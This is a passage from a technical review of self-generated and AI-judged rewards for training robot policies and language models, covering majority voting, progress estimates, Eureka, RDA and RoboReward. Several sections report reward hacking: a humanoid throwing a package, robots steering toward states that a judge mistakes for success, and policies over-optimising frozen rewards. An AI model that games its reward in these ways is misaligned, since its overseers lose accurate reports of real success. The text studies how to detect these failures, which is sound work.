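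For five language models, Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority votes with the update from true answers. They measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two, corrected for the chance differences between batches. A cosine of 1 means that the updates point the same way, and a negative one means that they pull in opposing directions. Majority voting scored 1 within the margin of error for all five. They tested other rewards on one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

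| Reward | Wrong rewards (%) | Cosine with true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| True answers, about a fifth flipped at random | 20.4 | 1.01 |
| True answers, the same share flipped according to length | 20.4 | 0.29 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.90 |
| Length of the solution | – | −0.42 |

The value of 1.01 is due to sampling error. The second and third rows have the same number of wrong rewards, but only the errors that follow a rule distort the update. Majority voting makes errors specific to each problem, whereas self-certainty favours the same kind of solution on every problem, so part of its error never cancels. Even after a correction for length, self-certainty's cosine was only 0.76–0.79 on two Llama models trained to follow instructions.

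The combined update from a batch can even correct problems on which the majority vote was wrong. In one model's first batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority, and the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. After 20 training steps, the majority had changed from wrong to correct on 13 of 66 difficult test problems. Chance differences between samples would produce about a third as many changes. The sharpening theorem cannot explain this, because it assumes that the most common answer never changes.

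Training on true answers still improved accuracy more. After 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting as the reward, and to 84.5% with true answers. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and only briefly. They also found that errors from successive steps shared a small common direction, so the errors accumulated slightly faster than purely random ones would.

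These results fit with the later collapse if errors mostly cancel during the first few dozen steps and gradually come to point in the same direction over the following hundreds. But the two papers disagree about what makes training safe. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when a model trains repeatedly on the same problems, and recommend new and varied ones. The other team's model trained on the same 32 problems for 600 steps without collapsing, but collapsed on larger sets. A large enough local change to the weights might explain both, but nobody has measured the direction of the errors during a collapse.

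### Penalties, second votes and outside checks

The most common safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the theorem, the reference for this penalty moves along with the model. If the reference stays fixed at the starting model, the best share for the most common answer also stays fixed. With β = 1 and a starting share of 0.60, the share would stop at 0.80. In practice β is far smaller. At β = 0.005, the value tested on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the formula multiplies the odds by e^200, so the share would rise to almost 1. This calculation is rough because GRPO also rescales the rewards, but it fits the test result, in which the penalty delayed the collapse by about 40 steps and made training less steady. A penalty strong enough to prevent sharpening would also prevent most of the improvement.

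T²VLA uses a β of 0.02, and its similarity rewards differ by much less than 1. If the rewards of two rollouts differed by 0.1, the odds between them could change by up to a factor of e^5, or about 150, which is a loose limit.

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, add a second vote. After the model has written its solutions, they make a temporary copy and train it for one step to avoid the tokens the model was most confident in. The copy then writes its own solutions. The method picks the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its shares of the first and second votes, 2*p*₀*p*₁/(*p*₀ + *p*₁). An answer with 60% of the first vote and 5% of the second scores 0.09, while one with 25% and 30% scores 0.27. The idea is that a correct answer should still appear when the model has to depart from its usual wording. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 50.9% over eight benchmarks with this method,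 compared with 50.2% with plain voting and 53.5% with true answers. A smaller Llama model gained more, rising from 27.8% with plain voting to 31.4%, close to the 31.5% it reached with true answers.

An outside check addresses the problem more directly. In *JURY-RL* (2026), Chen, Fu and colleagues take the most common answer in a group of the model's solutions and try to verify it with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If the check succeeds, solutions with that answer earn a reward of 1. If it doesn't, the answer may be wrong or the software may have failed to find a proof, so the method slightly penalises that answer and ranks the remaining solutions by how common their answers are among themselves. Each group needs only one check. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the method did about as well as training on true answers for all three models tested. On Qwen2.5-7B, both averaged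 43.9%, compared with 41.4% for plain voting.

Lean makes almost no mistakes, but the software that translates each problem into Lean's language does. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that passed the check were correct, compared with 75.9% of those that a language model accepted when acting as judge.

Chen, Fu and colleagues also tried rewarding the most common answer whenever the check was inconclusive. This did worse than plain voting on all three models, with a drop from 41.4% to 34.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that rewarding unconfirmed answers speeds up the collapse, but their formula doesn't support that. If the most common answer earns 1 whether or not the check succeeds, the check has no effect and the reward is the same as in plain voting. The gap must come from chance or some difference in the software, which suggests that results from this kind of training can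 vary a lot between runs.

For a robot, the equivalent of the Lean check would test only whether the pseudo-expert succeeded. A person or a sensor would judge one rollout in eight, and the software would skip the group if that rollout had failed. The reward would no longer be purely intrinsic, but this would prevent the failure on LIBERO-Long, where a stalled attempt became the example for the others. None of the robot experiments described here included this check.

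### Which parts of the argument apply to robot motion

Under a penalty, the best policy multiplies probabilities by e^(*r*/β). This general rule holds for movements as well as for text, as long as the rewards stay fixed and the robot's actions determine what happens next. The average log-probability of a discrete-action VLA is also computed with the same formula as in the language-model experiments. The raw-confidence run on LIBERO-Long therefore directly tested the same kind of reward, and it showed the same rise and fall.

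Even here, the proof sketch wrongly assumes that a more probable rollout always gets more reward. Because the reward is an average log-probability per step, this is guaranteed only when rollouts are equally long. A 500-step rollout averaging −0.5 per step has a total log-probability of −250, while a 200-step rollout averaging −0.9 has a total of −180, so the less probable rollout gets the higher reward. LIBERO rollouts can differ in length by that much.

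Confidence rewards carry an extra risk in continuous-action VLAs. A text token's log-probability can't rise above 0, but the log-density at the centre of a bell curve has no upper limit as the curve narrows. It is about 1.4 for a standard deviation of 0.1 and 3.7 for 0.01. If the policy can adjust this spread, it could keep raising a raw confidence reward by making its movements less varied, without making them any better. T²VLA avoids this by using the score only to rank rollouts.

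The theorem about majority voting doesn't apply to T²VLA. It requires answers that match exactly and a most common answer that never changes, while T²VLA gives graded rewards for resembling references that it keeps replacing. We can still reasonably expect the policy to settle on whatever it was most confident in at the start, and the one-shot failure looks like an example, but this expectation rests on an analogy with the theorem and doesn't follow from its proof.

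The argument that errors cancel is also only an analogy until someone measures a robot policy's updates. A VLA shares its weights across tasks as a language model does, but there are two reasons to expect less cancellation. First, T²VLA's batches contain 16 groups drawn from ten tasks, while Wilson and colleagues estimate that in one of their models the shared signal starts to dominate only at around 40 to 50 problems. Second, the errors of a confidence-based reward probably have a common direction, since a preference for stalling, or for closing the gripper at the usual moment, would push the policy the same way in every scene.

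## Can a robot judge its own progress from the demonstrations it was trained on?

A policy's confidence depends on how closely its movements follow the demonstrations, so it may not reflect a failure such as leaving a cube on the table. The demonstrations also provide a measure of progress, which is the number of steps left until the goal. If a demonstration reaches its goal at step 40, the camera image at step 10 is 30 steps away. Software can count these steps, so nobody has to label the images. A model trained to predict this number can estimate whether each of the robot's own actions brought it closer to the goal. Researchers have already trained physical robots using this kind of estimate as a reward.

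### Predicting the steps that remain

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, started from PaLI, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, and trained it on robot demonstrations with two objectives. Each training example contains an observation *o*ₜ, the action *a*ₜ that followed it, and a goal *g* that the robot reached at a later step *t*′ of the same recording. Training maximises the averages of

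log *p*(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ, *g*) and log *p*(*t*′ − *t* | *o*ₜ, *g*)

The first objective is ordinary imitation, and the second trains the model to predict the steps-to-go. The model outputs a probability for each possible number of steps, and *d*(*o*, *g*) is the mean of that distribution.

The robot then practises with two copies of the model. One copy is the policy, which changes during practice. The other copy stays frozen and supplies the reward for each action:

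*r*ₜ = *d*(*o*ₜ, *g*) − *d*(*o*ₜ₊₁, *g*)

An action that lowers the prediction from 30 steps to 28 earns a reward of 2. The frozen copy also ends the attempt and marks it as a success when *d* falls below a very small number of steps. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this rule much more reliable than training the model to predict whether the task was done.

The policy learns with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO or GRPO. REINFORCE makes an action more likely if the rewards from that step onward add up to a positive number, and less likely if the sum is negative. Each step of delay reduces a reward's weight in the sum by 10% (γ = 0.9).

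### A dropped peg

Suppose a robot is about to push a peg into a socket and drops it. The predictions before and after five successive actions might look like this:

| Action | Steps-to-go before | Steps-to-go after | Reward | Discounted sum from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the peg closer | 12 | 10 | +2 | −19.3 |
| Lines the peg up | 10 | 8 | +2 | −23.7 |
| Opens the fingers too soon | 8 | 40 | −32 | −28.6 |
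| Reaches down | 40 | 38 | +2 | +3.8 |
| Moves over the peg | 38 | 36 | +2 | +2.0 |

The update discourages the drop most strongly and encourages the recovery. It also discourages the two good actions just before the drop, but an action 20 steps before it would receive only about 12% of the penalty. GRPO with a success signal would give all five actions the same advantage.

In a simulated insertion task, Ghasemipour and colleagues recorded a rollout in which the policy dropped the peg and then picked it up at an angle that made insertion impossible. The prediction stayed high after this bad grasp, then fell when the policy dropped the peg again, because the robot could now pick it up properly. A hand-written reward term for grasping would have rewarded the bad grip and penalised letting go. This is one chosen rollout, so it shows what the model can learn but not how often its predictions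 are right.

Just after a slip, the model may consider both a quick save and a long recovery likely. For example, if it gives a 50% chance each to needing 5 more steps and needing 60, the average is 32.5, which matches neither outcome. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn about this kind of averaging in progress estimates in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. Their model follows one peak of the distribution from moment to moment. On a bottle-scanning task with many recorded mistakes, this cut the average error by 45% compared with taking the distribution's median. For a reward based on expected time, however, the average is the right quantity to use. It also makes the success rule cautious, because a 90% chance of being finished and a 10% chance of needing 60 more steps still average to 6 steps.

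### What the reward inherits from the demonstrators

Let *V*(*o*) = −*d*(*o*, *g*). If every step before the goal costs 1, this is the return that the demonstrators would expect from observation *o*, so *V* is their value function. The reward for moving from *o* to *o*′ can then be split in two:

*r* = *V*(*o*′) − *V*(*o*) = (1 − γ)*V*(*o*′) + [γ*V*(*o*′) − *V*(*o*)]

The part in square brackets is a potential-based shaping bonus with *V* as the potential. The policy is really optimising the rest. With γ = 0.9, that term is a penalty at every step equal to a tenth of the time the demonstrators would still need. The policy loses 4 points per step in a position where they would need 40 more steps, and 1 point where they would need 10.

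This encourages speed, so the policy can become faster than the people it learned from. In a small simulation, Ghasemipour and colleagues made the demonstrations wander through five waypoints before heading to the target. After practice, the policy took a nearly direct route.

The reward also favours situations that the demonstrators handled well, even when the policy could do better elsewhere. Suppose a robot is 30 steps from its goal at the demonstrators' pace and can choose between two grips. From the familiar grip, both the demonstrators and the policy need 20 more steps. From the unusual grip, the demonstrators need 40, but the policy needs only 10. If the predicted number of remaining steps falls evenly in both cases, the discounted return is about 17.9 for the familiar grip and 13.4 for the unusual one, so the policy learns to prefer the slower method. Ghasemipour and colleagues regard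 this preference for familiar states as a useful safeguard because it keeps the robot where its training data are good. It is also a milder form of T²VLA's bias against new solutions.

Using time as the label introduces two further biases. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that a slow but correct attempt has more time to go than a fast one in the same state. If people often paused above the socket before inserting the peg, the model would learn that this position is far from the end, and the robot would earn a large reward just for leaving it. The second bias arises because every training example comes from a recording in which the goal was eventually reached, so the model learns how long success takes when it happens, but not how likely it is. The model could therefore rate a risky position highly if people who reached it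 either finished at once or failed completely.

### Practice on physical robots

Most of the evidence comes from LanguageTable, a setup in which an arm pushes coloured blocks around a board according to instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". Ghasemipour and colleagues trained policies on part of its large set of human demonstrations and then let them practise moving one block to another. For a harder test, they replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which neither the policy nor the reward model had seen. These are the approximate success rates, in per cent:

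| Task | Before practice | After practice | Amount of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, simulated, 10% of the demonstrations | 45 | 75 | 10% more robot time |
| Blocks, physical, 20% or 80% of the demonstrations | 62–63 | 87–88 | about 20 hours on three or four robots |
| Banana, physical | 63 | 85 | about 8 hours on two robots |
| Blocks, simulated, trained on physical demonstrations | 22 | 59 | 3% more episodes |

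More demonstrations helped much less than practice. In simulation, eight times as many demonstrations raised the success rate of imitation from 45% to only 60%. On the physical robots, policies trained on 20% and 80% of the demonstrations performed about equally well before practice. Practice then added episodes equal to about 3% of the block-to-block episodes in the full dataset, or about 15% of those used to train the 20% policy.

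The banana rotated around its middle when the arm pushed it carelessly. After practice, the policy pushed it at the middle or the tips, which kept it on course. This is good evidence that the reward can teach a movement missing from the demonstrations. However, the banana policy started with an advantage because it had already improved by practising with blocks.

Ghasemipour and colleagues ran the physical block experiment three times with similar results, but they don't specify who or what judged success. If they used the model's own success rule, some of the gain could be reward exploitation, which a separate check by people would reveal. This is less of a concern for the simulated results, because a simulator can check the blocks' positions directly.

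Peg insertion was harder, with two arms, four camera views and far fewer demonstrations. In simulation, a policy that learned from 5,000 demonstrations and then practised for 2,500 episodes did better than one that learned from 10,000 demonstrations without practice, and almost as well as one that learned from 15,000. The team also built a physical copy of the task and trained an imitation policy for it, but the project ended before they could complete a practice run.

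### Why the reward model's pretraining matters

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested where the reward's accuracy comes from by changing only the model that supplied the reward, while keeping the same starting policies for simulated block pushing. One reward model had the full PaLI pretraining on images and text together, a second started from separately pretrained vision and language parts, and a third started from random weights. All three were then trained on the robot demonstrations to predict steps-to-go.

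The fully pretrained model gave the best results with every amount of data. With 20% of the demonstrations, it produced better policies than the second model did with 80%. The model that started from random weights brought almost no improvement when it had only 10% or 20% of the demonstrations. Much of what makes the reward useful therefore comes from images and text collected for other purposes. A laboratory that trains a small network from scratch on 245 demonstrations of one cube task is unlikely to get an equally useful reward.

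### The work that people still did

During the LanguageTable experiments, one operator watched all the robots. The operator put back blocks that fell off the board, shuffled any board that had gone a few minutes without a reset, and could stop an attempt if a station got into a bad state. The operator did not give rewards or mark successes. This took much less human labor than remote-controlled demonstrations, which need one person per robot for the whole time.

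Block pushing suits this arrangement because the next instruction can start from wherever a block stops. The cube task is less convenient because someone must take the cube out of the container after each success or teach the robot to do so. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* that software can reset a simulator, but restoring a real scene takes physical action. Even simple supervision can go wrong. Ghasemipour and colleagues left out an experiment covering all LanguageTable instructions because some operators had set up the stations incorrectly for part of it.

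People had also supplied the demonstrations and marked when each goal was reached. For the insertion task, they recorded 800 demonstrations by remote control and trained a smaller policy on them. That policy generated the thousands of successful examples used in the experiment.

The insertion task also needed a reward from the simulator, because success meant that the peg had reached the far end of the socket, which none of the cameras could see. The team added a small bonus whenever the simulator confirmed success. This part of the reward was environment-defined, and a physical version would need a sensor or a person to supply it. A reward model also can't be relied on to flag an inadequate view. Liang and colleagues tested 27 systems that score robot videos, and none signalled that the decisive view was missing.

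### When practice goes on too long

Ghasemipour and colleagues report that success rates can peak and then fall if practice continues. They don't know the cause, but suspect that the policy over-optimises the reward. The mechanism must differ somewhat from the collapse of majority voting, where the model's changing answers also change the reward. Here the reward model is frozen, so its mistakes stay the same throughout practice, and a policy that practises for longer has more time to find them.

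In simulation, the team stopped training when success seemed to level off, a judgment that requires a measure of true success. If a laboratory relied only on predicted steps-to-go, the reward might keep rising while the robot got worse, so the laboratory would need to check a sample of attempts from time to time.

A likely source of such mistakes is the lack of failures in the demonstrations. They rarely show a peg that has rolled under the robot, for example, so any estimate of progress in that scene is a guess. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest labelling some of the robot's own rollouts and adding them to the reward model's training data. Wang and colleagues did something similar for two tasks, parcel handling and bottle scanning. People marked 418 stretches of error across 3,156 recordings, and the training target falls during each stretch instead of rising with time. All of these recordings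 end in success, so they contain examples of recovery but none of permanent failure.

### Comparing the final image with successful endings

Intrinsic Robot Rewarding, the proposal by Schaffer and colleagues for the cube cell, would use less of each demonstration. It ignores how long the task took and keeps only the last image. The policy's frozen image encoder turns that image into a list of numbers, and the endings of all successful demonstrations form a reference bank. For a new attempt, the software finds the *k* most similar endings, averages their squared distances to get *D*, and computes

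score = exp(−*D*/τ)

where τ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. With τ = 0.2, a success at a distance of 0.02 scores 0.90. A cube resting on the container's rim might lie at 0.06 and score 0.74, because most of the image looks the same. To avoid rewarding a cube that only passes over the container, the software can take the lowest score over several final images.

The robot would receive this reward once, at the end. It would keep its imitation-trained policy and learn only small corrections to the hand's movements. These corrections could help with the most common fault, failing to centre the hand over the cube. They could not correct an early release, because the original policy would still control the gripper.

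There are no learning results yet. The starting policy's 28 successes in 50 trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 69%, so even a later score of 34 in 50 would fall inside that range. Schaffer and colleagues plan to run at least 100 baseline trials, and would choose the size of the later comparison based on the improvement they expect.

Some evidence suggests that a policy's image features contain information about success. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) collected 1,400 successful and failed LIBERO rollouts and trained a linear predictor on the frozen features of several models. They tested it on pairs of moments from the same task and time step, so it could not rely on differences in either. With features from π₀.₅, the predictor correctly identified the more promising moment in about 92% of pairs.

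This result is encouraging for Schaffer and colleagues' approach, but it tests an easier problem. The linear predictor learned which features matter from labelled failures. A plain distance to successful endings uses no labels, so it may give a shadow as much weight as the cube. General-purpose image encoders also did nearly as well as the VLAs in Zhang and colleagues' first test, so the useful information isn't specific to robot policies, and the main benefit of reusing the policy's encoder would be convenience.

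### Testing whether the reward is reliable

Schaffer and colleagues' plan sets out how to check a reward, so it is useful even to laboratories that choose a different one. The test cases include a cube beside the container, a cube still held above it, the wrong object in the container, an early release and a partly hidden result. The score should accept at least 90% of true successes and at most 2% of failures.

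Showing that the second target has been met takes a lot of data. If the score accepts none of 20 failures, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is still 14%. Lowering that limit to 2% takes about 150 failures with none accepted. The current policy would need around 340 attempts to produce that many failures, and many of those may be easy to recognise. Staging near misses is a quicker way to find the score's weaknesses.

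A weaker starting policy needs a more accurate reward. If the score meets both targets exactly and the policy succeeds 56% of the time, 98% of the attempts the score accepts are real successes. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, that share falls to about 70%.

Passing this test before training isn't enough, since practice can lead the robot to the very failures that receive high scores. Schaffer and colleagues would have people label videos throughout training without knowing the score or the training method, and would keep those labels out of the reward. If the score rises while the verified success rate doesn't, the policy is exploiting the reward. They also plan to train the same learner on human yes-or-no judgements, which would show how much performance is lost by using the automatic reward. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) similarly says that the behaviour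 a learned reward teaches is a stricter test of the reward than its prediction accuracy.

### Other robots that practise

The closest other result on physical robots comes from VLAC, a model that compares two camera images and estimates how much progress the robot made between them. It learned this mainly from the order of images in thousands of hours of human and robot recordings. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues used it to train robots on four tasks, including unfolding a mat and scooping rice (*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes.

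The same type of model can produce both actions and rewards, but in these experiments a two-billion-parameter model controlled the robot and a separate eight-billion-parameter model supplied the rewards. The policy started from nearly 100 remote-controlled demonstrations. Each success rate comes from only ten trials, so a result of 90% has a standard error of about 9 points. Training was often unstable, and a policy that went too long without a success could deteriorate beyond recovery. In response, the team added demonstrations or placed the robot in situations where it kept failing. With this help, the average final success rate rose from 88% to between 93% and 98%.

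A newer system needed little physical help but relied on an outside model to judge success. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), a robot chose which tasks to practise based on how well it had been doing on them. Its average success over five runs, scored independently by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, people had to restore the scene in 30 of 456 episodes and did not intervene in the rest. During practice, GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model, judged each attempt by comparing images from before and after it. Larger projects also still use the success signal. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) trains one policy across a fleet of robots and many tasks, with a reward of 1 when an episode ends in success and 0 otherwise.

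## How do rewards written or judged by other AI models compare?

Laboratories can also have a language model write the reward function as code, or have a vision-language model watch each attempt and score it. Neither kind of reward is intrinsic by the earlier definition, because the code reads object positions from a simulator and the vision-language model scores each attempt from outside the policy. But both spare people most of the work of designing a dense reward, so they are alternatives to intrinsic rewards.

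### Language models that write reward code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks. Their system starts from a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. The code shows which variables a reward can use, such as the positions of the cube and the fingertips. The system then repeats four steps:

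1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. The software trains a policy on each one that runs.
3. A fitness function scores each trained policy. The developers of the benchmarks had already written these functions, and for 20 of the tasks they are plain success checks.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, its fitness score and the value of each reward term at several points during training, and writes 16 new versions.

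If the reward term for reaching the cube climbs to 0.9 during training while the term for releasing it stays at 0, GPT-4 can infer that the arm reaches the cube but never lets go, and may increase the reward for release. Engineers use the same trial and error on a smaller scale. One search can train 80 policies over five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, while the people in Booth and colleagues' experiment tried about four rewards each.

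The paper's best-known result is that Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks. That figure seems to include ties, since the detailed results show Eureka doing better than the experts or about as well on 24 of 29 tasks. The PPO settings favored the human rewards, for which they had been tuned, but Eureka also had an advantage because it chose its rewards with the same fitness function used in the final comparison. Revision clearly helped, because two rounds of 16 rewards did better than 32 first attempts.

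Eureka needs a simulator because it trains so many policies. The physical block-pushing policies described earlier took about 20 hours of practice each, so 80 policies would take about 1,600 hours. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) identifies this amount of training as the main drawback of such methods. It also notes that a follow-up, DrEureka, automatically chose the random simulator variations that help a policy transfer to a physical robot.

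Eureka also needs a measure of true success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation, because the system cannot decide for itself what good performance is. For simulated manipulation, though, the success check usually takes little effort to write, and Eureka automates the part of the reward that takes much more.

### Checking how the robot succeeds

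A success check can accept unwanted behaviour. In one simulated task, a humanoid had to push a package gently to a target, but a reward from Eureka taught it to throw the package there. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by adding video to the reward search. In its system, RDA, GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, uses recordings of each trained policy to score every subtask from 0 to 1, and describes what went wrong. RDA keeps the reward whose policy has the highest average score, using these visual scores in place of Eureka's fitness function.

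In one round, the humanoid leaned on the package and pushed it to the target with its torso. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the package at only 0.5. It then rewrote the reward code to multiply the forward-motion reward by the lower of the two hands' contact values, so the humanoid earned none of that reward unless both hands touched the package.

On 12 tabletop tasks, policies trained with RDA's rewards succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 87% for Eureka, 74% for the benchmark's hand-written dense rewards and 17% for the success signal alone. On four humanoid tasks, RDA's success rate was 42%, slightly below Eureka's, but its policies followed the instructions more closely (0.70 against 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1). GPT-4.1 scored how closely the policies followed instructions by watching videos, which favours RDA because RDA had already selected its rewards using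 similar judgements. Human ratings would be stronger evidence.

Reward terms still conflicted under RDA, as they do when humans design rewards. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it, much as a reward for grasping can keep an arm from releasing the cube.

In a comparison experiment in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra built the simulated task and its evaluator before writing any rewards. Its search was much smaller than Eureka's, with two rounds of two candidates. Having the model write the evaluator means people don't even have to write a success check, but an error in the evaluator would misdirect every later step, so a person still has good reason to read its code.

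### Estimating progress during deployment

A model that scores camera images can work without a simulator. VLAC, described earlier, estimates how much progress a robot made between two images. Several projects use such estimates to improve a policy after ordinary training. EVOLVE-VLA (Bai, Gao and Shou, 2025) rewards a policy for estimated progress and updates it with GRPO. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that GRPO takes too much computation for a robot that has to respond in real time.

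Their own method, TT-VLA, updates the policy in the middle of an attempt. VLAC estimates progress *p*ₜ on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward is the change since the previous step:

*r*ₜ = *p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁

TT-VLA uses this number directly as the advantage of the action, ignoring everything that happens later. Liu, Liu and colleagues justify this with a short proof. Suppose a value function predicts that the robot will make all of its remaining progress, so that *V* = 1 − *p*. An action that raises progress from 0.4 to 0.5 then earns 0.1 but lowers the predicted future reward by 0.1, so its advantage is zero. The same is true of every action, so the policy learns nothing. But the proof assumes that the value function predicts success from every state. If it also predicted failures, its value would drop when the robot made a mistake, and the terms would no longer cancel.

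Ignoring later steps can penalize actions that are needed for later progress. Suppose the robot is holding a peg at a bad angle and has to let go to pick it up properly. Progress drops from 0.6 to 0.4 on release and later rises to 0.9. TT-VLA discourages the release with a reward of −0.2, even though it made the later improvement possible.

The gains in simulation were small. On pick-and-place tasks with changed starting positions or objects that moved during the attempt, OpenVLA's average success rate rose from 36.4% to 39.8%. With changed appearances, it rose from 39.8% to 41.9%. The largest improvement, from 36.3% to 42.9%, came when the object moved partway through, where adapting during an attempt should help most.

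*Retrieve-then-Steer* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses VLAC to decide which attempts to store. If an attempt's estimated progress passes a threshold, the software stores the movements up to the point of greatest progress. When the robot later encounters a similar scene, the software retrieves those movements and uses them as a starting point for the next movement, without changing the policy's weights. The average success rate on LIBERO's Long suite rose from 81.6% to 84.4% for π₀ and from 92.4% to 94.4% for π₀.₅. Like T²VLA, this method reuses the policy's own attempts, but it selects them using camera images rather than the policy's confidence. VLAC also received a video of one successful demonstration for each task.

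### Training a judge to recognise failure

Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them gets few examples of failure. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, created more by pairing successful videos with different instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot is a success for that instruction, partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and no progress if it is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Adding real attempts that people had scored brought the total to about 45,000 training examples.

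RoboReward scores a video of a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect), with 4 meaning that one minor requirement is missing. On a test set that people had checked, the larger version, with eight billion parameters, was off by an average of 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model specialised for robots, by 0.91. The general-purpose models compared all date from 2025 or earlier. On the part of the test set with naturally occurring failures, RoboReward's average error was 0.77. A near miss and a success are only one point apart, so a model with an error of that size could easily confuse them.

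Accuracy also varied a lot between robots, scenes and camera views. Gemini 3 Pro's average error was 0.37 on one set of recordings and 1.49 on another. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a judge with a good overall score will be accurate with its own robot and camera.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues then trained a policy on a physical arm with three different sources of reward. They used DSRL, an algorithm that leaves the weights of a continuous-action policy unchanged and learns which starting noise to give it. The success rates come from 20 trials per task:

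| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person marking success or failure | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward produced 64% of the gain that human labels did on the first task and 88% on the second, without having trained on either task. These percentages are similar to T²VLA's better results, but they come from a physical robot and a much weaker starting policy. They are also rough estimates, because with 20 trials a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

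Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *DenseReward* that a successful video relabelled with a new instruction still shows competent movement, so it never includes a missed grasp or a dropped object. They made such failures in a simulator by shifting the grasp target, switching off collision avoidance or twisting the gripper while it carried something. They automatically discarded any attempt that didn't fail as intended, such as a shifted grasp that caught the object anyway. The full dataset has about 27,000 episodes, including some from physical robots.

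DenseReward gives a progress score between 0 and 1 at every time step. The score should rise until the robot drops the object and then fall. The model's average error was 0.08 when its training data included failures and 0.13 when it didn't. On recordings from physical robots, the error was 0.26, about three times as high as in the simulator that produced the synthetic failures. RoboReward's error on those recordings was 0.48. This comparison favours DenseReward, because RoboReward was trained to score whole attempts and the test labels follow DenseReward's rules.

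On a physical arm, adding DenseReward to DSRL raised the success rate from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. Each figure comes from ten trials, so chance could explain both differences. Fang and colleagues also kept a task completion signal in the reward, so the experiment tested DenseReward as an addition to that signal, not as a replacement.

### One demonstration as a yardstick

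*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on ordinary videos to detect whether two short clips show the same stage of an event. The method needs neither examples of robot failures nor a large robot dataset. For a new task, people record one successful demonstration, and the software cuts it into overlapping clips. During practice, it finds the clip that best matches the robot's last few camera images. If that clip comes from 60% of the way through the demonstration, the estimated progress is 0.6.

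The robot earns a reward of 1 only if this estimate is higher than any before it in the same attempt and the match is strong enough. Without the second condition, called the confidence gate, a crumpled cloth might earn a reward for weakly resembling the folded cloth near the end of the demonstration. Confidence here refers to the match between images, not to the policy confidence that T²VLA uses.

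In one pair of cloth-folding attempts, RARM gave the failure half as much reward as the success. When Yang, Wang and colleagues applied the same rule to progress estimates from four other models, the failure earned 82% to 97% as much. Without its gate, RARM gave the failure 1.89 times as much as the success. This is only one pair, but the results of training on a physical two-armed robot are consistent with it. The table shows how many of 30 trials succeeded after 90 practice attempts with DSRL. RoboMeter is another trained reward model.

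| Task | Before practice | Success signal | RoboMeter | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over an object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM beat the success signal on every task, with the largest margin on folding. At the starting success rate of 2 in 30, a robot would complete only about six folds in 90 attempts, which gives it very little to learn from, while RARM also rewards partial folds. On the handover task, the robot had fewer successes with RoboMeter than with the plain success signal, which shows the risk of a poor judge. In RARM's simulated experiments, every method also received the success signal, so those results are weaker evidence of what a progress reward can do alone.

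RARM has a weakness that steps-to-go rewards avoid. Its measure of progress can only rise, so a robot that drops the cube just above the container isn't penalized. The robot keeps the reward it has earned and earns nothing more until it gets further than before. Yang, Wang and colleagues also warn that camera images may not reveal a weak grip, and that tasks with repeated stages are difficult because the same scene appears at several points in the demonstration.

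### Success classifiers and a few human labels

Before vision-language models became common, researchers trained small networks to tell images of success from images of failure. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) used the logarithm of the network's success probability as the reward. They explain that this often goes wrong because the classifier is accurate only on images like its training examples, and training steers the policy towards any scene that the classifier mistakes for success.

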